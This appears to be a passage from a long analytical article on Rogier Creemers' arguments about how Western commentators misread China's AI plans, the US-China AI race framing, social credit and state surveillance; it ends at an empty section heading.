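# Rogier Creemers on Western misreadings of China's AI ambitions and the AI race

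## Who Rogier Creemers is and which accounts of China he disputes

Rogier Creemers is an assistant professor of modern Chinese studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He studies how the Chinese government regulates digital technology and tries to govern with it, and in 2017 he and three others translated China's national plan for artificial intelligence into English. He has since argued that Western commentary makes China's AI policy look more coherent, centrally directed and single-minded than it is. In particular, he disputes the common accounts that China and the United States are in a race for AI leadership that only one of them can win, and that China's digital policy is at bottom a single project of surveillance and social control.

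Creemers grew up in Belgium and came to the subject through the Chinese language. In an interview, Kalavinka Advisors' *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, he describes a degree in sinology, a year at Peking University, a second degree in international relations, and a doctorate at Maastricht on world trade rules and Chinese copyright. He shifted his focus from Chinese media regulation to the internet when he took a research post at Oxford in 2011. At Leiden he leads "The Smart State", a project on data-driven government. His Leiden University staff page, *Rogier Creemers*, also lists him as a co-founder of DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University that has translated and explained Chinese technology policy documents since 2017. Most of his own work, he told Kalavinka, also rests on policy and regulatory texts, which are usually easy to get. Reading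 a whole plan reveals dozens of aims that a headline leaves out. Texts are weaker evidence of what a city police bureau later does with its budget, so his claims about implementation need support from other sources.

Creemers argues that Chinese digital plans bundle many aims, most of them domestic and some in conflict with each other. The ministries, Party bodies and local governments that carry out the plans have their own interests, so results vary. Anyone who reads a plan as the design for a race, or for total surveillance, will therefore overestimate how unified it is. The plans still matter, because the government puts money and political effort into them. Creemers also does not treat Chinese companies as independent of the government. A Chinese company is "expected to support the government" in reaching its development goals, he said in remarks reported in Leiden University's *Rogier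 Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025). No single essay of his appears to contain the whole argument, so this account reconstructs it from a 2017 brief, his work on social credit (Chinese schemes that record rule-breaking by people and companies), a 2020 essay on Party ideology, a 2023 book review and later interviews.

### How China makes and carries out a plan

Much of the dispute is about what kind of document a Chinese plan is. Official language encourages readers to take the plans literally. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, credits China's rise to Five-Year Plans going back to 1953 and writes of "following the blueprint through to the end".

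Those Five-Year Plans cover the whole economy. The Party leadership first issues recommendations, the State Council (China's cabinet) drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress (the legislature) approves it. For seventy years, a mix of written rules and custom governed this procedure. In March 2026 the Congress passed a Law on National Development Plans. NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) describes it as the first statute on how Five-Year Plans are made, and the first Chinese statute to give Party documents and institutions detailed roles.

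The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) through a shorter process, by its own notice, on 20 July 2017. The plan's headline goal, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Even the 2026 law would not have applied to the AIDP, because it defines a "national development plan" only as a Five-Year Plan, according to a summary published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

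Ministries have a stake in such a document well before the State Council signs it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of Creemers' fellow translators, saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology in the AIDP and read the plan as partly the ministry's bid to stay relevant. In their part of the joint brief by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, they called the ministry "waning" and noted that the plan tied AI to virtually every other major science programme and provided for a new office at the ministry to promote it.

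After the State Council issues a plan, the bodies below it write their own. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a three-year action plan for AI. The science ministry set up advisory committees and coordinated the work. Provinces and cities then drew up AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, competing to become national centres, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*.

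Party bodies sit above this structure and also operate within it. The senior one for digital policy is the Central Cybersecurity and Informatization Commission ("informatization" is the official term for applying information technology to the economy and administration). In an interview with Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*, Creemers explained that Xi Jinping chairs the commission and that its members are the heads of all the important Party and state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, houses its secretariat. Creemers has also written a report on these institutions, and the summary in Leiden Asia Centre's *China's Cyber Governance Institutions* mentions both Xi's personal leadership at the top and "complex and often conflicting relationships" underneath. So when Creemers describes Chinese policy as fragmented, he means that authority below Xi is divided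 among bodies with different interests.

A plan of this sort is neither a law nor a budget. The AIDP called for laws and ethical rules on AI, but other bodies had to write them. Even for the Five-Year Plan, the agenda of the 2026 session of the Congress listed the plan, the central and local budgets, and the bills as separate items. Singer and Sheehan found that the AIDP created no new financial mechanism. It steered an existing one, government venture capital funds, towards AI. China had been setting up these funds since 2005, and added an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018.

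Central officials designed China's high-speed rail network, state-owned companies mostly built it, and the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in about a decade. AI policy works differently, according to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The central government circulated what MacroPolo called a "wish list" of technologies and left ambitious local officials to pick the items that might get them noticed. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a fund for AI companies. The rules for promoting officials are not public, so MacroPolo's account of their motives is an inference, though a plausible one. MacroPolo also said that the drive for Chinese-made AI chips and the military parts of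 the plan were far more top-down.

Beijing knows that loose control causes problems. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) interprets the new planning law as an attempt to take discretion back from ministries and local governments, after years in which plans shifted with changes of staff and local leaders borrowed heavily for vanity projects. If that reading is right, the law is fairly good evidence that Chinese plans have tended to change as lower levels of government carried them out. It also suggests that this past drift may be a poor guide to the next decade.

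### The race framing

The AI race framing is the view that the United States and China are in a contest for AI leadership that one will win and the other lose. Its most authoritative statement is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. In the introduction, the White House says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argues that whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem" (the chips and models, and the developers and customers who build on them) will set the standards that everyone else has to use, and will gain the economic and military benefits. Asia Times quotes the plan's comparison with the space race and counts more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, objected that Washington was treating AI as a contest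 with "a single finish line and a single victor".

The slogan has serious arguments behind it. One is that early leads in technology can compound. If most of the world's developers build on one country's chips and software, a latecomer has to offer something much better to win them over. Another concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If the first country to build AGI could immediately use it for weapons and further research, coming second might be worth very little. China's State Council has also used the language of rivalry, describing AI in the AIDP as "a new focus of international competition".

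The American account of an AI race with China starts with the AIDP. By February 2018, MacroPolo reported, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and high-ranking officers were using it as evidence of a new "space race". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how companies soon took up the argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind their Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", in an episode first reported by the New Yorker. He argued that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

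The argument then moved from testimony into policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines. ChatGPT came out the next month, and the supposed prize became AGI. Key officials came to believe that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. Under Trump the prize changed again. Several of his advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

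A government racing towards AGI has reason to keep its best chips from China, while one racing for market share has reason to sell them there, which is roughly what Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have argued. The race framing depends on a single goal, so it is weaker if its supporters cannot agree on what that goal is.

Transformer emphasises that defence contractors, investors, and the AI companies that invoked China against a Californian safety bill in 2024 profit from the framing. It also discloses that its own main funder financed two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's approach. These interests don't show whether the framing is true, since a company can make money from an accurate warning. Judging that requires looking at what China is doing.

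### The techno-authoritarian framing

The techno-authoritarian framing is the view that China's digital policy is chiefly a unified, AI-driven project of surveillance and social control. Newspaper versions are often crude, but Weber (2025) argues for it more carefully in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democracy movements abroad.

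Weber begins with the East German secret police, who could record any number of conversations but needed officers to listen to the tapes. AI removes much of that labour. Software can now pick a face out of video footage, flag a post for its angry tone even if it contains no banned word, and search millions of records for unusual behaviour. In Weber's account, the Chinese Communist Party has been building towards this since 1998, when it began the Golden Shield, a nationwide plan for integrated digital surveillance that also included the Great Firewall censorship system.

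The best example in the report is the "city brain", which looks for patterns in data from traffic cameras, energy meters and municipal records. It also displays a live model of the city in a command centre, where officials can see vehicles, pedestrians and police on one map. Hundreds of Chinese cities have one. Officials have used them to trace Covid contacts, monitor river pollution and watch for illegal assemblies. In Hangzhou the system clears a path through traffic for police cars, which helps in emergencies but also gives protesters less time to gather. In Xinjiang, the authorities have linked facial recognition cameras to automated controls on where people may go.

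Weber judges that state surveillance remains legally unconstrained, even though a Chinese citizen won a lawsuit against a zoo over facial recognition and China later adopted a privacy statute. The 2017 intelligence law also obliges companies to cooperate with the security services. Creemers would not have to dispute this last point, since he also says that the state expects companies to serve its goals.

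Weber then argues that the system can be exported. Chinese AI surveillance products have reached more than eighty countries, and two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, held about 34 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras in the first three quarters of 2024. Weber points out that Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money for such equipment, though some analysts had predicted that poor governments could not afford it, and that China helps with free trials, subsidies and state loans. Others have objected that Chinese surveillance depends on a vast organisation of police and informers that buyers lack. Weber replies that many autocracies have those too, and that China a decade ago had fewer than one uniformed officer for every seven hundred people, against one secret policeman for every 166 in East Germany. The comparison is weaker than it seems because it sets uniformed police against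 secret police, but Weber is right that China is not the only country with the manpower. More recently, Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, has extended the worry about exports to Chinese AI models, which carry the Party's information controls wherever people use them.

The report is strongest on what Chinese authorities have bought and what Chinese firms can build and sell. It is weaker on how well the parts work together, and some of its description comes from the seller, such as Alibaba's claim that its city brain is one of the largest public AI systems in the world. Weber also concedes that these systems have often covered only a single city, although regional versions have begun to appear around Shanghai and Hong Kong.

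In *Disrupting the Chinese State* (2016), Creemers wrote that data-driven government could reduce the old distance between Beijing and the provinces, described in the proverb "the mountains are high, and the emperor far away". He thought it equally likely that the existing faults of Chinese government would reappear online.

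## 2017: reading China's national AI plan

The AIDP sets goals for three dates. In DigiChina's translation, they are:

| By | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries in technology and applications | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world-leading level in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
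| 2030 | A world-leading level in theory, technology and applications | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

At the exchange rate of the time, the 2030 targets came to about $151 billion and $1.5 trillion. Ding (2018) estimated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that even the 2020 target would require the core industry to grow tenfold in three years. The State Council also wanted ethical norms for some uses of AI by 2020 and a first set of AI laws by 2025.

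Most of the document lists tasks. The research tasks range from the theory of machine learning to quantum computing and chips that imitate the brain. The economic tasks cover factories, banks, warehouses, fisheries and orchards. In public services, the State Council wanted AI to help teach children, diagnose patients, read legal documents for judges and keep old people company. It also wanted AI for police surveillance and military command. Other sections cover 5G networks, tax breaks, technical standards and programming lessons in schools. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

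### "Not a Moonshot"

Creemers called his part of the August 2017 brief "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". He begins with how China's leaders define a problem. They hold that each period of history has a "dominant contradiction", a basic tension that the country must resolve before it can move to the next stage. Creemers compares policymaking to a champagne pyramid, a tower of glasses in which wine poured into the top glass spills down into the rest. The dominant contradiction is the top glass. Analysing it produces lesser problems, which produce more in turn, and officials have to solve them all.

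According to Creemers, the top-level problem in 2017 was the tension between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity, which showed up as both poverty and weak government. Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping had looked to science and technology for a solution. Healthcare is an example of how one problem creates others. China's ageing population raises medical costs, so the State Council asks for AI systems that can read scans and monitor patients at home. Those systems need shared data and common standards, and creating these becomes a further task.

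The plan covers so much because its drafters were working through a list of national problems and proposing AI as the remedy for each. In an interview with Digital Asia Hub (2017), Creemers said that the leadership saw AI as a "magic bullet", and that China's technological fixes tend to create new problems that need more technology.

Creemers treated informatization as the precedent for the AI plan. Under informatization, the government had opened websites, released official data and widened internet access. It wanted to promote economic and social development and to help Beijing learn more about what was happening in the localities, but these aims sometimes conflicted. Internet use grew quickly and some Chinese companies became enormously successful, but neglect of security and compatibility left faults that persisted in 2017. For example, Beijing worried about depending on foreign technology,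 yet it had long tolerated unlicensed and therefore insecure copies of Windows.

Creemers thought the AI plan had the same problem of mixed objectives, which the moonshot comparison was meant to show. The Apollo programme had to send someone to the Moon and bring them back safely, and in July 1969 anyone with a television could see whether it had succeeded. He wrote that the AIDP looks more like "a Santa's list", with little indication of how to get the presents other than by spending money.

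The plan's own goals bear him out fairly well:

- **Becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.** The State Council attached no measure to this, and the obvious measures disagree. By its own account, China already ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents in 2017, while lacking major original results.
- **Making major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025.** Somebody has to decide which breakthroughs are major.
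- **Building a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030.** This looks like a goal that an accountant could check. However, Ding found the line between core and related industries fuzzy. Some Chinese plans put robots and smart vehicles on the "related" side, whereas the AIDP lists them among its new AI industries. With a target for related industries ten times the size of the core one, a small shift in the boundary could decide whether China hits the number.
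- **Protecting privacy while monitoring public moods.** The State Council asked for stronger privacy protection, and also for systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Progress on the second could easily be a setback for the first. The Moon landing had no such difficulty.

The industry ministry's three-year plan is a good counterexample. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry wanted facial recognition to detect more than 97 percent of faces in complex moving scenes by 2020, and to identify more than 90 percent correctly. It wanted Chinese speech recognition to reach 96 percent accuracy. It also set targets for the speed of AI chips (128 trillion operations a second) and even the market share of smart televisions. So the moonshot comparison fits the State Council's plan better than it fits the whole programme, since a lower body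 did turn some of the aspirations into numerical targets. Still, there are dozens of separate targets, and meeting them all would not show whether China led the world.

### Something for every ministry

Creemers also attributes the plan's sprawl to a bureaucracy that requires consensus. He writes that several sections, phrases and terms are there "to soothe ruffled feathers." In the interview he compared the plan to a Christmas tree, with something on it for every part of the administration, because a plan like this needs their support.

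He doesn't identify the phrases in the brief, which makes the claim hard to check, but the official account of the drafting is at least compatible with it. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave that account at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the plan came out. Li said the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had drafted the plan with other bodies. Several hundred experts took part, and he said the text brought together a consensus of all sides.

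The "1+N" scheme may have been included to placate people who ran existing programmes. The "1" was a new flagship research project on AI, and the "N" covered existing work with some connection to AI, including programmes on brain science, quantum computing, farm machinery and a deep-sea station. Anyone who ran one of those programmes could find it in the plan. But AI is useful in most of these fields, so the list might simply be sensible coordination.

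### Two warnings

Although Creemers calls the plan a wish list, he warns against treating such plans as "merely a paper-generating exercise". He argues that drafting one takes real political capital and that considerable resources would follow. Li's briefing supports this view, since the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, had approved the text before its release.

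Creemers also considers it an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Foreign analysts look at how Chinese policies affect world affairs and their own countries' companies, but he argues that the Chinese side was concentrating on its own enormous social problems. Modernising the military was one goal among others, such as containing health costs, moving people around big cities and making civil servants more accountable.

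The word "merely" in that second warning is important, because rivalry did help to produce the plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the AIDP called this a "Sputnik moment" and said it made officials rethink their approach to AI. When a reporter at the July briefing asked about challenging American dominance, Li replied that China had not written the plan to challenge any country and was responding to its own economic and social needs. But he had opened the same briefing with Xi's instruction to seize the initiative in AI, and an official denial is weak evidence anyway. The long list of domestic uses is better evidence for Creemers. It shows that the plan had other purposes, though not that competition was a minor one.

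### What his co-authors saw

The other two parts of the brief by Creemers and colleagues reach different conclusions from the same text. Triolo and Webster, who saw the plan as a bid for relevance by the science ministry, doubted that officials would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They thought the companies' momentum would probably put China among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference."

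They also questioned what it would mean to lead in AI. A Chinese company might build the best software for understanding Chinese and still have nothing to sell to speakers of other languages. Self-driving cars need detailed local maps. Different uses of AI need different inputs, and much of the work crosses borders, so it may not make sense to speak of one country leading in AI as a whole. This challenges the race framing more directly than anything in Creemers' own part of the brief.

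Kania took the ambition more seriously. She described the plan as an "extensive and detailed agenda", backed by sustained focus and significant funding, that might allow China to surpass the United States. She stressed the research that could change the field's direction, such as brain-inspired AI and machine learning on quantum computers, and the plan to share advances between civilian and military institutions. But she also listed the shortages of talent and chips that the State Council had admitted, and she expected that moving a breakthrough from civilian to military use would not always be easy.

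Creemers and Kania differ mostly over the plan's breadth, which he reads as a sign of competing objectives and she reads as a sign of commitment. The text can't settle this, because a government might write much the same document whether it meant every word or was trying to placate its ministries. The agencies' later actions are more informative.

By February 2018 Kania was more cautious. In *China's AI Agenda Advances*, published in The Diplomat, she wrote that hype about China's rise in AI could obscure its real progress. She reported a burst of activity across the science bureaucracy, but thought it might be too early to say whether state support would speed up or hinder AI development. New research parks might lack skilled people, and the funding might inflate a bubble. She still expected China to be at the forefront of the field.

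### Who coordinated the plan

The State Council gave overall coordination to a leading small group for science and technology reform, one of the high-level committees through which the leadership steers policy. The new office inside the science ministry was responsible for day-to-day work. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) dates this office to September 2017 and counts 15 other participating agencies. Kania writes that it started at a launch meeting in November, with at least 15 bodies in all, led by the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC. Probably the State Council set up the office in September and the ministry announced it in November.

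Three of the participants, about a fifth of the total, represented military interests. They included two departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. This share fits Creemers' description of military modernisation as one goal among several, though not a negligible one.

The science ministry was an awkward choice of leader because it was small, though it controlled most central government research funding. The NDRC could hand out subsidies quickly and at its own discretion, and New America judged it at least as influential as the ministry. In October 2017 the NDRC announced its own AI research programme and an industry alliance that brought in more than 200 companies. The ministry's new advisory committee had 27 members, only five of them from companies.

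Companies nonetheless carried out much of the plan. The science ministry named four of them as a "national team" and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech recognition for iFlytek. New America pointed out that none of these projects was new, and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. It added that earlier national drives for the "internet of things" and big data had appeared to peter out. All this best fits Triolo and Webster's reading. It also gives Creemers some support, since one would expect a plan that had to please everybody to produce something like a coordinating office with so many members and a stronger agency running its own programme alongside it.

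### A vague plan or a detailed one?

In a 2020 essay on Party ideology for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Creemers was struck by "the level of detail and intricacy" of the AIDP's path to its objectives. He saw research support, specific projects, training and financial reform as parts that interlocked and supported each other. Taken literally, this conflicts with his 2017 judgement that the plan gave little insight into how China would reach its goals, apart from throwing money at them.

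Creemers's later judgement describes the plan's range of methods more accurately than his 2017 remark, which undersold it. The State Council proposed many measures besides spending, including new university departments, shared patent pools, local trials and annual progress reviews. But the 2017 remark was right in an important respect, because the funding section gives no overall sum and the State Council put off deciding which body would do each task and by when. An official could not tell from the plan what to drop if money ran short.

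A plan can be detailed without reflecting agreement, which resolves much of the remaining tension. If every ministry needs its own item, the plan will be long and specific, but its aims may still conflict. The champagne pyramid was already an orderly scheme, so even in 2017 Creemers thought that the leaders reasoned systematically. In 2020 he traced this habit to systems engineering, which treats society as a complex system that officials can adjust, but he did not conclude that the adjustments would work. Elsewhere in the Nesta essay he expected that public-sector AI projects might disappoint for quite some time, because companies guarded their data and the government's own data was unreliable.

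The two descriptions are mostly compatible, but only if Creemers had a higher opinion of the plan's design in 2020 than in 2017. In 2020 he also put more emphasis on rivalry, listing national security, "most significantly competition with the United States", among the leadership's three main reasons for wanting AI.

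## 2018–2020: social credit, surveillance and Party ideology

Between the AI brief and the Nesta essay, Creemers wrote about social credit, which many Western reports described as a central computer that scored every Chinese citizen. In *China's Social Credit System*, Creemers (2018) examined the government's own documents and concluded that the system was closer to "an ecosystem of initiatives" with a similar logic than to a single machine for social control. He also called it "a relatively crude tool", whatever the government's intentions for AI, but warned that this might change.

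The idea of social credit dates from the early 2000s. Unpaid debts, ignored court rulings and counterfeit goods had led Chinese leaders to fear that a lack of trust would hold back growth. The sociologist Lin Junyue proposed pooling records on people and businesses, then rewarding or punishing them for their conduct.

Chinese cities began building social credit systems before the central government did. Hangzhou started a scheme in 2002 that involved 69 government departments and also rated the performance of civil servants. The State Council published its first national guidelines five years later, which mostly concerned the economy. Its better-known 2014 plan set goals for 2020. In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, a report for the research firm Gavekal, Creemers (2020) describes that plan as an effort to reconcile and centralise "a welter of local initiatives" already under way.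 The NDRC led the work, joined by the Party's anti-corruption, internal security and propaganda bodies and the Supreme People's Court.

*Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral dissertation, also finds that local differences and competing bureaucratic interests shaped the social credit system. It comes from Creemers' own university, so it is not fully independent support. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* gives an anecdote from 2019. Researchers asked local officials what social credit was, and one official said he couldn't figure it out and asked whether they could tell him.

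### Blacklists without scores

At the national level, the main tool is the blacklist. The Supreme People's Court runs the most far-reaching one, which covers people and companies that fail to obey a court judgment. More than 40 agencies and other organisations supply information for it or impose its penalties. Someone on the list can't fly, take high-speed trains or stay in expensive hotels, and will struggle to get loans or certain jobs. Hotels and Alibaba's shopping sites have to enforce the list too. To get off the list, the person has to comply with the judgment.

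Creemers called the social credit system "actually quite boring". Creemers (2018) explains in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* that people get no numerical score and are simply on a blacklist or off it. Other national lists cover matters such as tax fraud, pollution and misconduct on trains, usually with narrower penalties. The central database behind them has about 400 categories of information. Some are very petty (the culture ministry reports overdue library books), but around 80 percent of the categories concern businesses. The NDRC and the central bank lead the system, while the police and propaganda authorities have a limited supporting role.

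Creemers says that officials intend blacklisting to be disproportionate, since it comes on top of any direct punishment. In an interview for *The social credit system*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, he gives the official rationale for the travel ban, which is that someone who won't pay a court debt shouldn't be able to afford expensive plane tickets. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen treat disproportionate punishment as an inherent defect of the system. The China Story reports that the court blacklisted some companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan (about $70) and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

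Some local governments do keep scores. Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points. Residents lost 10 for abusing a dog and 100 for burying someone in too large a grave. Neighbourhood volunteers supplied some of the information.

### Why people confused it with Sesame Credit

Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. It used machine learning to score users of the Alipay payment app from 350 to 950, based partly on how much they spent with Alibaba and how many high-scoring friends they had. An executive suggested that someone who bought nappies would seem more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day, though the company later denied that purchase choices affected scores.

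Sesame Credit was voluntary, and a low score brought no penalty. Creemers describes it as part credit rating and part loyalty scheme. Few people in China had credit histories while Alibaba was growing, so the company needed other ways to tell whether buyers and sellers would keep their word. Foreign journalists combined Sesame with the state's plans and concluded that the government was scoring citizens on their shopping and friendships.

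The central bank refused Sesame a permanent licence because Ant was rating the same people it wanted to lend to. In 2018 the bank helped create a joint credit company, Baihang, in which Ant, Tencent and six others each held 8 percent. Ant and Tencent then declined to give Baihang their data.

Creemers slightly overstates the separation when he writes that Sesame and the state system had nothing to do with each other, since Alibaba enforced the court's blacklist on its own platform. But in that case the state gave information to the company, whereas in the popular story the company gave shopping data to the state.

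### Samantha Power's description

Samantha Power, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, gave a well-informed person's version of the popular story in a lecture at Harvard on 4 February 2020. Creemers quotes it at the start of his Gavekal report and calls this kind of account "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail". Her claims hold up unevenly against his evidence:

| Power's claim | Creemers' account | Assessment |
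|---|---|---|
| The system uses AI | Blacklisting follows a court or administrative decision, and no algorithm makes it | Wrong about decisions, but Shenzhen used facial recognition to catch jaywalkers |
| It uses purchases and social media posts | It uses government records and no commercial data | Wrong |
| It uses people's movements and religion | Tracking people is the job of the separate surveillance system; he does not discuss religion | Mostly wrong about movements; open on religion |
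| It uses the records of family and friends | It does not rate people by what their friends or relatives do | Wrong, though Sesame counted friends |
| Every citizen has a continually updated score | Individuals have no national score, but some local governments score residents | Wrong nationally, partly right locally |
| The score can decide access to jobs, social services and travel | The court's list restricts some jobs and most fast travel; Zhejiang province's scheme includes suspending welfare payments | Largely right about the penalties, wrong about a national score |
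| It can lead to preemptive questioning | Penalties follow a specific violation | Wrong about social credit |

Power was wrong about how social credit works, but much closer to the truth about what it can do to someone. Most of her details have a real source somewhere in China, and her error was to merge them into one system covering the whole population. Even preemptive questioning has a basis in Xinjiang, where the authorities use a platform that combines camera footage, phone scans and informers' reports into a risk score for each person, and can detain people because of their score. Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes the platform in a March 2026 interview with CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*.

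Creemers overstates his case a little when he says flatly that social credit "does not involve artificial intelligence". That is hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen cameras he mentions a few pages later. In 2018 he had been more careful and said that some local trials collected information through facial recognition.

### What Creemers concedes about surveillance

Creemers treats surveillance and social credit as different projects. The police use surveillance to collect new information about people who interest them, whereas social credit combines records that the government already holds. In 2015 the government launched Sharp Eyes, a programme to put cameras in all "key public areas" by 2020. He cites an estimate that China had 500 million surveillance cameras by December 2020, or one for every 2.8 people. He thought the system was still fragmented but clearly moving towards "more, better,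 and more coordinated surveillance".

The police had designed their surveillance systems to follow fairly small numbers of criminals and dissidents, and the systems struggled when Covid required them to track a whole population. Facial recognition failed when people began wearing masks, until the company Hanwang adapted its software and sold it to the Ministry of Public Security. Local governments also adopted health-code apps, which gave each user a green, yellow or red code and restricted the movements of anyone without a green one. The apps had no formal link to social credit, but Creemers thought they showed how social credit might one day merge with surveillance.

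He also wrote in 2018 that for issues such as Uyghur separatism and subversion, the government had other tools, "much more targeted and scary". MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021) similarly found that more invasive security platforms had advanced quickly and faced far fewer limits than social credit.

This concession limits what his social credit work can prove. Creemers refuted the most popular example of the techno-authoritarian framing, but someone who believes that China's digital policy is chiefly about control could drop that example and still point to the cameras and to Xinjiang.

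### One ambition, many obstacles

In the Nesta essay, Creemers argues that Party ideology is the best guide to what the leadership wants from AI. The Party believes that society obeys objective laws (*guilü*), as nature does, and that anyone who understands them can engineer society. Qian Xuesen, known as the father of China's missile programme, explored whether complex systems theory could be used to predict and control the social order.

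If society has knowable laws, then social problems have correct answers, and the Party regards itself as the only organisation able to find them. "The keyword is unity," Creemers writes in the Nesta essay. In the Party's view, conflict is a sign that somebody has made a mistake, so the government should educate the well-meaning majority and protect the country from a small number of "enemies", and individual rights must not get in the way.

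AI appeals to the leadership because engineering a society of more than a billion people takes a great deal of information. Officials hope that sensor data will be more truthful than local governments' reports. They also want to use AI to help with the shortage of rural doctors and teachers and to watch for unrest. These uses are linked, because the Party expects people with decent public services to protest less.

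The ambition Creemers describes is therefore about as unified as anything in Weber's account of data-centric authoritarianism. Creemers's claim about fragmentation applies to the execution. Access to reliable data is one obstacle, as the Baihang dispute shows, but he also identifies a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Letting self-improving software make decisions weakens the Party's monopoly on political decisions, but keeping a person in charge of each decision preserves the faults of the existing bureaucracy. In the Nesta essay he expects little trouble in healthcare, where people mostly agree on the goal, and more in the courts.

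In the Gavekal report, Creemers argues that social credit is unlikely to become an automated, AI-driven system of repression, because a Party so attached to its own authority won't hand decisions to an algorithm. This is plausible, but an official can keep the final say and still use AI to decide whom to investigate. The argument therefore gives very little reason to doubt that AI will make repression easier, even if officials still make the decisions.

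### The reply from those who stress repression

*The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*, from the American think tank CNAS, accepts that many Chinese surveillance systems are fragmented and imperfect. But it argues that the Party's early attempts to control the internet were imperfect too, and that the Party later did what many had thought impossible. This is a good objection to treating fragmentation as permanent.

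More recent evidence suggests the tools have improved. Weber reported in 2025 that city brains were spreading from single cities to regions. Ryan also describes iFlytek's 206 System, which analyses evidence and recommends criminal sentences, and software that tracks prisoners' emotions. When his institute's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements". Ryan also says that state-funded laboratories are building language models in Tibetan and Uyghur to detect dissent.

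This casts doubt on Creemers' suggestion that the Party's wish to decide for itself will restrain AI, though it doesn't make Power's account of social credit accurate. When software recommends a criminal sentence, a judge remains formally in charge, but a defence lawyer cannot examine the recommendation.

How well AI surveillance works is a separate matter. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, find that it has made anonymous organising much harder, above all in Xinjiang. Yet recorded protests in China have continued to rise, and they call the evidence ambiguous. Surveillance may be preventing other protests that nobody can count. (Even this careful essay lists social credit as part of the surveillance apparatus and says it "tracks behaviour across domains".)

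Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give a mathematical reason for doubting that AI can predict dissent. Suppose a million people include ten real threats to the regime, and the software judges 99 percent of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a real threat. The police can make the software less sensitive, but then they miss more of the ten. Identifying a known suspect on camera is much easier, so AI helps most with targeted repression, a use of AI that Creemers had already conceded.

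They also describe a 2022 case in Henan province, where local officials reportedly turned savers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest after a banking scandal. Creemers had been right to worry about the health codes. The case also shows that fragmentation doesn't protect citizens, because local officials with their own interests could abuse a powerful tool without a unified national system.

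### Social credit since 2020

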